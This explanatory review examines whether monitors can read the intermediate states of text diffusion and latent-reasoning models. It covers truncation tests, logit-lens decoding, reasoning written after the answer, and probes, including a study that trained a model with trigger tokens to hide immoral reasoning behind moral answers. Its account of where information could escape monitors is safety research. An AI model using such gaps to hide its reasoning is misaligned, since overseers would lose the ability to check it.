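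The totals are less reliable than the ratios. Gemma 4 26B A4B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some parts of the network. The automatic calculator counts the sorting of tokens between those parts, although Engels and colleagues explain that this sorting adds no real depth. This is probably why the larger Gemma 4 31B has a bound of only 13,750.

### Two rules for what counts as readable

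DiffusionGemma's figure is 1.1 or 28.6, depending on what counts as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues look at what training pushed a value to be. They expect people to understand a value if training made it imitate human text and other pressures were weak. They apply this to the intermediate outputs of text diffusion models and to weighted mixtures of tokens. Their argument requires training to apply a single denoising step at a time. If training ran several steps before comparing the result with real text, it would also shape the intermediate outputs to be useful to later steps, and those outputs might drift away from ordinary meanings.

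In work at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, Sheffield and colleagues apply a stricter rule. They count a value as readable only if it consists of tokens whose meanings come from pretraining. A weighted mixture of embeddings is not readable under this rule, because nothing like it appears in the text the model learned from. LLaDA and Dream therefore have low opaque depth, while DiffusionGemma and CADD, the coupled method from Apple, have high depth. Soft-masking would also have high depth.

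A developer can apply the stricter rule before training a model, but later evidence can't change the result, even if people turn out to read the mixtures easily. Sheffield and colleagues take such evidence seriously, but they think inspecting a model's internals is unlikely to fully replace reading its written reasoning, and they expect inspection to work less well as models grow. They also suspect that token-only diffusion models will reason less legibly than autoregressive ones, even though their rule assigns both a low depth.

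### Cutting the distribution down to a few tokens

DiffusionGemma's program computes a distribution over tokens before it produces the carried vectors, so it can save the distribution and nobody has to decode the vectors. A person can read the most likely tokens, but the distribution also contains hundreds of thousands of tiny probabilities, which could carry information that no one would notice.

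Engels and colleagues tested whether the model needs this tail. At every step and position, they kept only the $k$ most likely tokens, or only those with a probability of at least $p$, and spread the remaining probability evenly over the rest of the vocabulary. For example, if "tea" has a probability of 0.50, "coffee" 0.25 and "milk" 0.15, and no other token reaches 0.03, then setting $p = 0.03$ keeps those three values and divides the remaining 0.10 equally among the other 262,141 tokens. This preserves the tail's total probability for the next step but removes the information about which tokens had it.

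They ran the restricted model on programming problems, competition mathematics and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Keeping eight tokens, or all tokens with probability above 0.03, matched the unmodified model. The threshold allows at most 33 tokens per position and may keep none where the model is very uncertain.

The tail is therefore unnecessary for these tasks on average, but the unmodified model may still use it, and some individual problems may depend on it. A developer could rule out any use of the tail by deploying the restricted model, which never passes it to the next step.

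In August 2026, other researchers repeated the test and found that truncation often made the model loop, repeating the same token over and over. They then used a gentler sampler, with up to 96 steps, higher temperatures and an entropy budget of 0.02, which largely prevented the loops. With this sampler, passing only the top token at each position preserved most of the accuracy. They concluded that the sampler, rather than the missing information, had caused most of the damage.

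The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* supports this explanation. It describes similar loops in an earlier checkpoint that had its full distribution but was limited to 48 steps, so the loops can occur without truncation. However, the gentler sampler allows twice as many steps and accepts tokens more cautiously, which also gives the visible tokens more opportunities to carry whatever the vectors have lost. One guess per position may therefore be enough only when generation is slower.

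### Guesses about nearby words

A short list of tokens is useful to a monitor only if the tokens mean what they appear to mean. To test DiffusionGemma's lists, Engels and colleagues generated responses to 800 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They ran all 48 steps and compared each leading token with the finished text. They counted a token as interpretable if it matched the final word at its own position or a word within ten positions on either side. If it matched none of these, it could still count by being similar in meaning to one of them, which they defined as being among that word's 50 nearest neighbors in an embedding space. They treated all other tokens as uninterpretable.

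With the 0.03 threshold, more than 85% of the tokens fell into one of the matching groups even in the first steps. Most of the carried information therefore seems to be guesses at the final text, some of them in slightly the wrong position. A smaller share of the tokens in the top-eight lists matched, especially late in generation, when the model is often nearly certain of one token and the other seven are therefore arbitrary. Those seven could still carry hidden information, so the threshold is the better choice for monitoring.

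The matching rule is loose, but chance can't explain this result. Even with 21 positions and 50 neighbors for each, the matching groups cover at most about 0.4% of the vocabulary. Common words and punctuation will match by chance more often than that figure suggests, because they appear in almost any stretch of text. The rule can also be too strict, since it counts a readable alternative as uninterpretable if the model later abandons it, and abandoned answers may be the most interesting ones for monitoring.

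Probabilities can also help predict whether an answer is right, though not on every task. Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential*, recorded DiffusionGemma's entropy when it accepted each token. On school mathematics, a correct response had lower entropy than an incorrect one in about 75% of comparisons. On factual questions, the figure was 47%, no better than chance.

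### How well monitors do with the finished text

Engels and colleagues also tested the chain of thought on a public set of monitorability evaluations. In some, the researchers add a hint to a question and check whether a monitor can detect from the response that the hint changed the model's behavior. In others, the problem can be solved only with certain theorems, and the monitor checks for evidence that the model used one.

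Monitors did about equally well with DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4. DiffusionGemma wrote less reasoning on every evaluation, which probably put it at a disadvantage, since longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor.

Only six of the twelve evaluations produced usable results for both models, so the comparison leaves out some of the behavior that monitors most need to catch. The excluded evaluations include a test for deliberately wrong answers, where at least one of the models responded too little to the intervention, and a test in which a model might lie about having read a chart, where DiffusionGemma never misbehaved.

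The monitors also read only finished text, so their success doesn't show that anyone can read the carried distributions. Most responses covered many canvases, which DiffusionGemma writes in order, each with access to the earlier ones, so over a long response it reasons much like an autoregressive model. Monitoring could be harder when all the reasoning fits into one canvas, or if later models use larger canvases.

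### Reasoning out of order

Knowing what a model guessed at each step doesn't explain why the guess changed. Engels and colleagues call the first kind of understanding variable transparency and the second algorithmic transparency. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a diffusion model whose text reads "The answer is 8" after one step and "The answer is 7" after the next. A reader can't see the reasoning behind the change. The order of the words in an autoregressive chain of thought gives some indication of what led to what, but within a diffusion model's canvas, a later word can influence an earlier one.

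DiffusionGemma was asked how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, and told to give the answer before the reasoning. At step 4, its top prediction for the answer was 9. Over the next three steps, it filled in the reasoning, including the square roots of the endpoints, and then changed the answer to 8. The finished response shows no sign of this correction. Sometimes an early answer settles before the reasoning can change it.

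In programming tasks, the model often wrote the core logic first and filled in variable names and comments afterward, including some that appear earlier in the code. It also fixed the length of a response before its content. When asked to explain photosynthesis in two sentences, it predicted with near certainty after the first step that every position beyond 55 would be empty, and the final response had 50 tokens.

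The distributions also show words whose position is still undecided. While writing the description of a function that checks brackets, the model gave "bracket" some probability at many neighboring positions at once. Engels and colleagues call this token smearing. In sequence smearing, whole phrases overlap. At step 3 of the square-number problem, the model gave roughly equal weight to a one-digit answer and a two-digit answer, and the two-digit answer would shift all the following words by one position. Listing the leading tokens at each position doesn't show which of them belong together, so a reader could struggle to recover the two phrases. The examples so far involve spacing, and Engels and colleagues found no convincing case of the model holding two phrases with quite different meanings.

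In another experiment, DiffusionGemma had to continue a number sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, while replacing any final digit 3 with the word "Gold". It sometimes solved this by writing the 3, using it to work out the later terms and only then replacing it. In those cases, the saved canvases contain the 3, which the model needed, but the response doesn't.

Saved canvases have limits too. In 600 responses, Asaria and colleagues found a moderate tendency to accept tokens from left to right, except in structured data, where the order was close to random. On mathematics, code and open-ended requests, the sampler accepted an average of 13 to 26 tokens at once, so the record can't show which of them came first. In 380 of the responses, at least one accepted token later became noise again. (Asaria and colleagues describe the model as masked, but rejected positions receive random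 tokens.)

### Lower-ranked guesses that change the answer

The August 2026 follow-up looked for cases where the model needs more than its top guess. In one task, DiffusionGemma had to pick a letter and then write the letter three places later in the alphabet. It normally wrote G and J. Partway through generation, the researchers raised the probability of H at the first position but left G as the most likely letter. One step later, the top guess at the second position changed from J to K, the letter three places after H.

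A lower-ranked guess can therefore affect the result of a computation elsewhere in the text. When the researchers added several letters at once, the matching results all became more likely more often than chance would predict, so the model seems able to work on a few alternatives in parallel. The researchers found no such effect for multiplication or absolute values. Shifting a letter may be a special case, because a network that represents the alphabet as a circle can shift every letter by the same rotation.

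These probabilities were artificial, so the researchers also looked for a case that arises without interference. They asked the model for a palindrome made of whole words. For the first few steps, its text read "All leaves fall when leaves fall all", while the probability of "All for one and one for all" rose from almost zero until it replaced the first phrase. When the researchers removed that probability partway through, the switch didn't happen.

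In the palindrome case, a monitor that saw only the top token would have had no warning of the change. One guess per position may be enough to preserve benchmark accuracy, but explaining a particular answer can require several. Even so, the alternatives in both experiments were ordinary letters and words with their usual meanings. The researchers found no unreadable complex reasoning in the distributions.

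They did find that some answers settle before the reasoning meant to support them. To measure whether an answer depended on its reasoning, they replaced part of the reasoning with random tokens, kept those tokens fixed at every step, and checked how often the answer changed. On easier problems, the answer often settled early and stayed the same despite the random tokens, so the written reasoning was at least partly a justification added afterward. On harder problems, the answer depended more on the reasoning and tended to settle after it.

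This pattern fits the argument for monitoring, which is that models need to write down their reasoning only when a problem is hard enough. But a diffusion model can run many steps on one canvas before any of its text is final. Problems that would force an autoregressive model to reason in writing may therefore be easy enough for a diffusion model to answer first and explain later.

### Training that could make the guesses harder to read

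Engels and colleagues, who work at the company that built DiffusionGemma, don't claim that other models with carried vectors will be equally transparent. They attribute their results partly to the averaging step, which ties each vector to token embeddings, and partly to how the model was trained. They warn that a large amount of reinforcement learning that rewards only final outcomes could make the vectors much harder to understand. Such training rewards the model for passing on any information that improves the outcome, whether or not it resembles a guess at the text.

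DiffusionGemma has already had some training of this kind. Its second training stage used reinforcement learning to improve the model's answers and teach it to finish in fewer steps. This stage raised the average score on GPQA and a programming benchmark by 10 points. It also made the predictions much more certain, which leaves less probability in the tail and may have made truncation easier. Running the same test on the checkpoint from before this stage would show whether it did.

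Monitoring the intermediate guesses would also mean processing many more tokens. Saving one token per position at each of 12 steps produces 3,072 tokens for each 256-token canvas, and saving eight per position produces 24,576. Engels and colleagues did not test whether this extra material helps monitors.

### What carries over to soft-masking

The result with DiffusionGemma's gentler sampler resembles that for Dream-7B, where one guess worked about as well as three. Soft-masking doesn't need a truncation test, because it passes on only the top $k$ tokens and a few weights, all of which a developer can save. Residual Context Diffusion would need the test, because it averages over the whole vocabulary.

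With $k = 3$, the full record of guesses passed between steps when writing 1,024 tokens in 128 steps contains about 195,000 guesses, 190 times the number of tokens in the finished text. Many will be repeats, and a monitor might need to read only the changes.

Soft-masking also comes close to meeting Brown-Cohen and colleagues' condition on training. Its two-pass training blocks gradients between passes, so it never directly rewards a guess for helping the next pass. Reinforcement learning over whole responses could remove this safeguard.

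It is less certain that soft-masked models use their guesses as DiffusionGemma does. Hersche and colleagues didn't check what the carried tokens were or whether monitors could use them. A retained mask also contains no word of its own, so a masked model may rely more on what it receives from the previous step. *PreDiff-LM* (2026) describes a masked model that feeds back its whole predicted distribution. With half the tokens masked, removing this feedback raised perplexity from 69.0 to 214.0, so a masked model can come to depend on it. The experiment removed all of the feedback, so it doesn't show how much of the distribution the model needed.

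Soft-masking's weights are harder to interpret than its tokens. A weight of 0.556 for "tea" looks like a measure of confidence, but its exact value could also carry information with no obvious meaning. Rounding the weights during generation would test this. One could test the tokens by replacing the carried guesses with words of similar meaning, adapting a check that Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest for written reasoning. If accuracy fell sharply, the model might be using information in the original tokens beyond their ordinary meaning. The model would first need some training on such replacements, because unfamiliar inputs can lower accuracy by themselves.

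## Whether carried hidden vectors can be read

DiffusionGemma builds its carried vectors from token embeddings. The vectors in loopholing, Cross-Step Recurrent Refinement, MetaState and CCDD come from the network's own computation or imitate an encoder's vectors, and they need not correspond to words.

There seems to be no published study of what carried hidden vectors contain once a model has learned to use them. Jo and colleagues measured how loopholing changes the predicted distributions, Xia and colleagues tested which parts of MetaState improve accuracy, and Zhong and colleagues examined LLaDA's hidden states before adding a carried state. The closest experiments are on left-to-right models that reason in vectors.

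### Applying the output layer

The simplest way to read a hidden state is to apply the model's own output layer to it and list the most likely tokens. This technique, the logit lens, dates from a 2020 blog post by a writer called nostalgebraist. In the notation of *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the lens computes

$$\text{logits}_\ell = W_U\, h_\ell,$$

where $h_\ell$ is the hidden state after layer $\ell$ and $W_U$ is the output matrix, which gives every token a score (its logit).

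Researchers mostly use the lens on middle layers, where it is unreliable because the output layer learned to work with the last layer's format. Loopholing avoids this problem because it carries the final hidden state. The lens then only returns the prediction the model made at that step, which a developer can save without extra computation.

Cross-Step Recurrent Refinement carries the state from before the final normalization, so the lens has to include that normalization. In small masked models the normalization also depends on the noise level, and *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) tested a version of the lens that accounts for the noise level. That paper applied the lens to four ordinary diffusion models at every layer and step. Predictions formed gradually in the two small models and abruptly, at particular layers, in Dream and LLaDA. Zhong and colleagues found that LLaDA's early layers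 predict tokens poorly. A design that carried a middle layer's state would therefore be harder to read.

Reading vectors at filled positions requires more caution because Loopholing's loss for masked models covers only masked positions, so it never directly trains the final state at a visible token to predict anything. In ordinary LLaDA, the lens recovered visible tokens more accurately than masked ones, but this mostly repeats what the text already shows. The vector at a visible token could contain other information about the sequence.

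### What a short list of tokens leaves out

The full set of logits leaves out almost nothing. Let $W$ be the output matrix, with $V$ rows (one per token) and $d$ columns, and let $h$ be the normalized hidden state. If the columns of $W$ are linearly independent, so that $W$ has full column rank, then $\ell = Wh$ has only one solution:

$$h = (W^\top W)^{-1} W^\top \ell.$$

This condition is easy to check and should hold when $W$ has 50,257 rows and 768 columns. Probabilities are almost as useful as logits, because they determine $\ell$ except for a constant added to every score, and usually only one value of that constant is compatible with $\ell = Wh$.

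The final normalization removes the vector's length and, in some models, its mean. But loopholing and Cross-Step Recurrent Refinement both normalize the carried vector again before using it, so the next step doesn't receive its original length either. The vector therefore doesn't necessarily contain anything that the full distribution lacks.

But a monitor would read only a few tokens. If it records the exact probabilities of the ten most likely tokens at a position, that gives ten equations for 768 unknowns, so the hidden state can still vary in at least 758 dimensions without changing the record. In LLaDA, whose hidden states have 4,096 numbers, it can vary in at least 4,086. Many of these variations would change only the probabilities of unlikely tokens. If 1,000 unlikely tokens share 0.1% of the probability and the logit of each rises by 1, their share grows to about 0.27%, and the probabilities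 of the leading tokens barely change.

Only experiments can show whether later steps use such differences. As with soft-masking, training never directly optimizes a loopholing state to help the next pass, but the second pass learns to use whatever the state contains, including details that hardly affect the prediction.

In the comparison by Deschenaux and colleagues, replacing the hidden state with an averaged embedding, which depends only on the distribution, improved accuracy on GSM8K but made generated web text worse. They trained separate models with the hidden state and the averaged embedding, so the result shows that a model can do without the hidden state on GSM8K, but not that a model trained with it ignores the fine differences.

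### A truncation test for hidden states

Engels and colleagues answered this question for DiffusionGemma by cutting its distributions down to a few tokens, which left accuracy unchanged. A similar test would work for loopholing, but a hidden state isn't a sum of token embeddings, so one can't simply delete the unlikely tokens. One could instead build a substitute that preserves only the leading scores. Let $K$ be the $k$ most likely tokens, $W_K$ their rows of the output matrix, $\ell_K$ their logits and $\bar h$ the average normalized state at that step. The substitute is

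$$h' = \bar h + W_K^{+}\,(\ell_K - W_K \bar h),$$

where $W_K^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse. If the rows of $W_K$ are linearly independent, $h'$ gives the $k$ tokens exactly the same scores as before and otherwise stays as close as possible to the average. One would check that no other token overtakes them, pass on $h'$ at every step and measure accuracy for different values of $k$.

If accuracy held with ten tokens, a short list would cover what the model needs for that task. A drop could mean that the list leaves out something the model needs, or that $h'$ is unlike any vector the model has received. Brief fine-tuning on the substitutes would help separate these explanations, as would a gentler sampler, which removed most of the apparent damage in DiffusionGemma. The test should also treat masked and filled positions separately.

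### Which designs allow a direct reading

The designs differ in how much of this a developer could do without training anything new.

| Design | Where the vector belongs | Available reading |
|---|---|---|
| Loopholing, Cross-Step Recurrent Refinement | A position in the text | The model's own output layer |
| CADD | A masked position | Comparison with the token embeddings |
| CCDD | A position in the text | A decoder trained on the encoder's vectors |
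| MetaState | No position | No direct reading, only what the memory adds to each input embedding |

In Cross-Step Recurrent Refinement, every position can use every other position's old vector, so the lens shows what a vector predicts but not which positions use it. The attention weights would give some indication of which positions do.

CCDD's vectors have no output layer of their own. One could feed them to CCDD's network with every token masked and look at its predictions. But in training, fully masked text always comes with vectors of pure noise, so the network would be receiving a combination of inputs it was not trained on.

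MetaState is the hardest to read because its memory slots aren't tied to positions in the text or to a vocabulary. A developer could record the vectors that the Injector adds to the input embeddings, and this would capture everything the memory contributes to the next run of the frozen model. But these vectors may not resemble the embedding of any word, and a slot can hold information for several steps before the Injector uses it.

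### Recovering arithmetic from continuous thoughts

Coconut and CODI train autoregressive models to reason in vectors. After the question, the model feeds its final hidden state back in as the next input instead of choosing a token. CODI passes each vector through a small network first. The model repeats this a fixed number of times and then writes the answer. Both methods use written solutions for training. Coconut gradually replaces the written steps with vectors, while CODI trains the model to match a version of itself that reasons in text.

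In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) trained both kinds of model from GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.2-1B, with six vectors per question. On two logic benchmarks, the models almost always gave the same answer without any of the vectors, so there was little to interpret. The rest of the study uses school arithmetic, where the models did need some of the vectors.

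The researchers listed the ten most likely tokens for each vector and searched the lists for a correct solution in which every intermediate result appears after the numbers it depends on. In one problem, someone solves 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. The top tokens for three of the vectors were 30, 40 and 70, the two subtotals and the answer.

Across the four models, the search found a correct solution in 65–93% of the problems the models answered correctly and in 24–36% of those they got wrong. In a control that searched for five solutions from other problems, it found at least one in only 2–8% of cases. The search could use numbers from the question as well as from the vectors. Without the question's numbers, the rate for correctly answered problems fell to 8–17% in three of the models, so the vectors mostly contain intermediate results.

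In three of the study's models, the ten most likely tokens held at least 90% of the probability in the median problem. In CODI with Llama, it took 5,000 tokens to reach 90%, yet the search still succeeded for roughly two-thirds of that model's correct answers. The leading tokens can evidently be informative even when most of the probability lies in the tail, though the model may be using the tail too.

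Dilgren and Wiegreffe then tried to recover the reasoning without knowing the solution. They guessed which calculation a vector represented, changed a number in the question and checked whether the vector's top number changed as expected. For Coconut with GPT-2, they found a complete chain of steps that passed this test in 93% of correct answers if only one of three changes had to work, and in 67% if all three did. The vectors track the calculation, but the answer could still come from elsewhere in the network.

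### Answers that don't follow the recovered reasoning

*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (Chang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) used the output layer to read the vectors in Coconut-style models, and recovered words from the corresponding reasoning steps with a top-token accuracy of 38%. But the paper also tested whether the answers depend on these vectors, by swapping them between problems. Replacing a problem's whole sequence of vectors with another problem's changed only 2.5% of answers, while the same swap with written reasoning changed 95%.

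Removing the vectors changed 10.7% of answers, more than inserting the wrong vectors did. This suggests that the model depends more on having something in those positions than on the vectors' specific content. The vectors can still steer the answer, since small edits designed to push an early vector toward a chosen answer changed more than 20% of responses.

Chang and colleagues nevertheless describe the swap as transferring a reasoning plan. They point out that the model's probabilities shifted toward the other problem's answer 48.3% of the time, compared with 30.0% with written reasoning. This is weak support because so few answers changed.

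Ouali, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos (2026), in *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching*, made the swap more precise. They changed one number in a question to create a twin with a different answer, then gave the model the original question with the twin's reasoning. The answer followed the inserted reasoning in 97% of cases for written reasoning, 32% for CODI and 7% for Coconut. Some of the failures may have occurred because the model had reasoned wrongly about the twin.

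These results are consistent with the successful decoding, because a model can learn to compute the answer directly from the question while its vectors also record the usual steps. A monitor that decoded the vectors would then read a sensible calculation that had little effect on the answer.

FLaRe, by Ouali and colleagues, is the closest of these systems to coupled diffusion. An encoder compresses a written solution into eight vectors, and the model learns to generate such vectors from random noise before it writes an answer. In the twin test, its answers followed the inserted vectors in 37–40% of cases. This rose to 76–91% among pairs where the model had answered both questions correctly, so the vectors affect the answer much more when they contain good reasoning.

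In FLaRe, a trained decoder turned the final model's vectors into text with the correct answer on 62.6% of GSM8K problems, but the model itself answered only 59.1% correctly from the same vectors. The decoder writes one token at a time and can turn a slightly wrong vector into a well-formed solution, so its text may contain reasoning that the model couldn't use.

### Monitoring without translation

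A monitor can use a model's internal vectors without turning them into words. One way is to train a probe, a small classifier that takes the vectors as input and usually detects one property. In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) compared probes with monitors that read text. They added to each question a hint containing the correct answer, and the monitor had to detect whether the hint had changed the model's answer. They tested CODI and SIM-CoT, a variant trained with a decoder that writes out each vector's reasoning step, on a 1-billion-parameter model.

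Probes at the answer token did best in most cases. The monitor scores below are AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On GSM8K, a monitor that read only CODI's answer scored about 0.81. Adding text from the logit lens raised this to about 0.89, close to the 0.92 for a model that writes out its reasoning. On SVAMP, a different set of arithmetic problems, adding the lens text raised the score by only 0.02.

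SIM-CoT's decoder didn't help on commonsense questions, where it produced the same uninformative phrase, beginning with "People", for every vector. The logit lens returned mostly unreadable fragments. Success in arithmetic may depend heavily on intermediate results being single numbers. The behavior was also artificial, because Ferreira and colleagues had fine-tuned the models to rely on hints.

Ramjee (2026), in *Ulterior Motives*, used probes to look for harmful reasoning behind harmless answers. He trained a GPT-2 Coconut model on 10,000 social situations with two trigger tokens. One was meant to induce immoral reasoning while the answer stayed moral, and the other let that reasoning affect the answer. The model's answers were moral 91.7% of the time with only the first trigger and 12.4% of the time with both.

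The probe learned to distinguish questions with both triggers from questions with only the second. Ramjee then tested it on questions with only the first trigger and questions with neither, whose answers look alike. Its accuracy was 89.4% on the first vector but fell steadily to 58.3% on the sixth (chance is 50%). He concludes that monitors should concentrate on early vectors.

A simpler possible explanation is that the probe detects traces of the first trigger token rather than immoral reasoning, since the two groups differ by that token's presence in both training and testing. These traces might also fade from one vector to the next. A better test would induce the same reasoning in several ways and leave some of them out of the probe's training.

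Probes work on diffusion models. *D²-Monitor* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses them to detect unsafe prompts in four versions of LLaDA, none of which carries a state between steps. At each denoising step, it averages the hidden states across all positions and classifies the result with a linear probe. If the linear probe is nearly undecided at more than a set number of steps, a larger probe examines that part of the generation.

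This method had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 83 to 90 out of 100 on WildGuardMix, a collection that includes many prompts designed to evade safety systems. When Liu and colleagues trained it on WildGuardMix and tested it on two other collections, it scored 67 to 75. A fine-tuned language model that reads the prompt generalized better, scoring 80.4 and 74.5 on those collections. The task is also easier than finding hidden reasoning, because the evidence is in the prompt, where a person can read it.

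### What should carry over to diffusion models

The logit lens should work at least as well on loopholing and Cross-Step Recurrent Refinement as on Coconut. A diffusion model's loss directly trains the final state at a masked position to predict the missing word, while Coconut's loss skips the positions that hold vectors. But the readings may reveal less. Coconut and CODI learned from written solutions, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that this may be why the two models' vectors are readable. A loopholing model trained on web pages learns to predict the text, so its top-ranked tokens are probably guesses at the finished wording, not steps of a calculation that the text omits.

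Loopholing also produces far more vectors to read than Coconut does. It passes about a million when it writes 1,024 tokens in 1,024 steps, while Coconut uses six per question.

Coconut ignores the content of its vectors, but it is less certain that diffusion models will. LLaDA did much worse when Xia and colleagues erased MetaState's memory, but the removal and swapping experiments suggest that a model can need a memory without following what it contains. The twin test could settle this for loopholing. One would run two versions of a question with the same visible answer tokens, insert the carried state from one into the other, and see which answer the model completes. One would have to swap the state at every step, because the network recomputes it each time and could otherwise use the original question to recover.

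Ramjee's advice about early vectors doesn't apply directly to loopholing. Coconut's vectors form a short sequence, but loopholing updates one vector per position at every denoising step, so "early" could mean an early step or an early position. The probes from *D²-Monitor* should need less adaptation because they already read hidden states across steps, but they would still need retraining on a model with a carried state.

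FLaRe makes it plausible that a decoder could turn CCDD's vectors into readable text, but FLaRe's encoder learned to make its vectors decodable and CCDD's did not. None of these studies is a close counterpart to MetaState. Probes may be the most practical option for MetaState because they need no vocabulary. Each slot has a learned identity vector that stays the same across texts, so a developer could train a separate probe for each slot to find out whether particular slots specialize.
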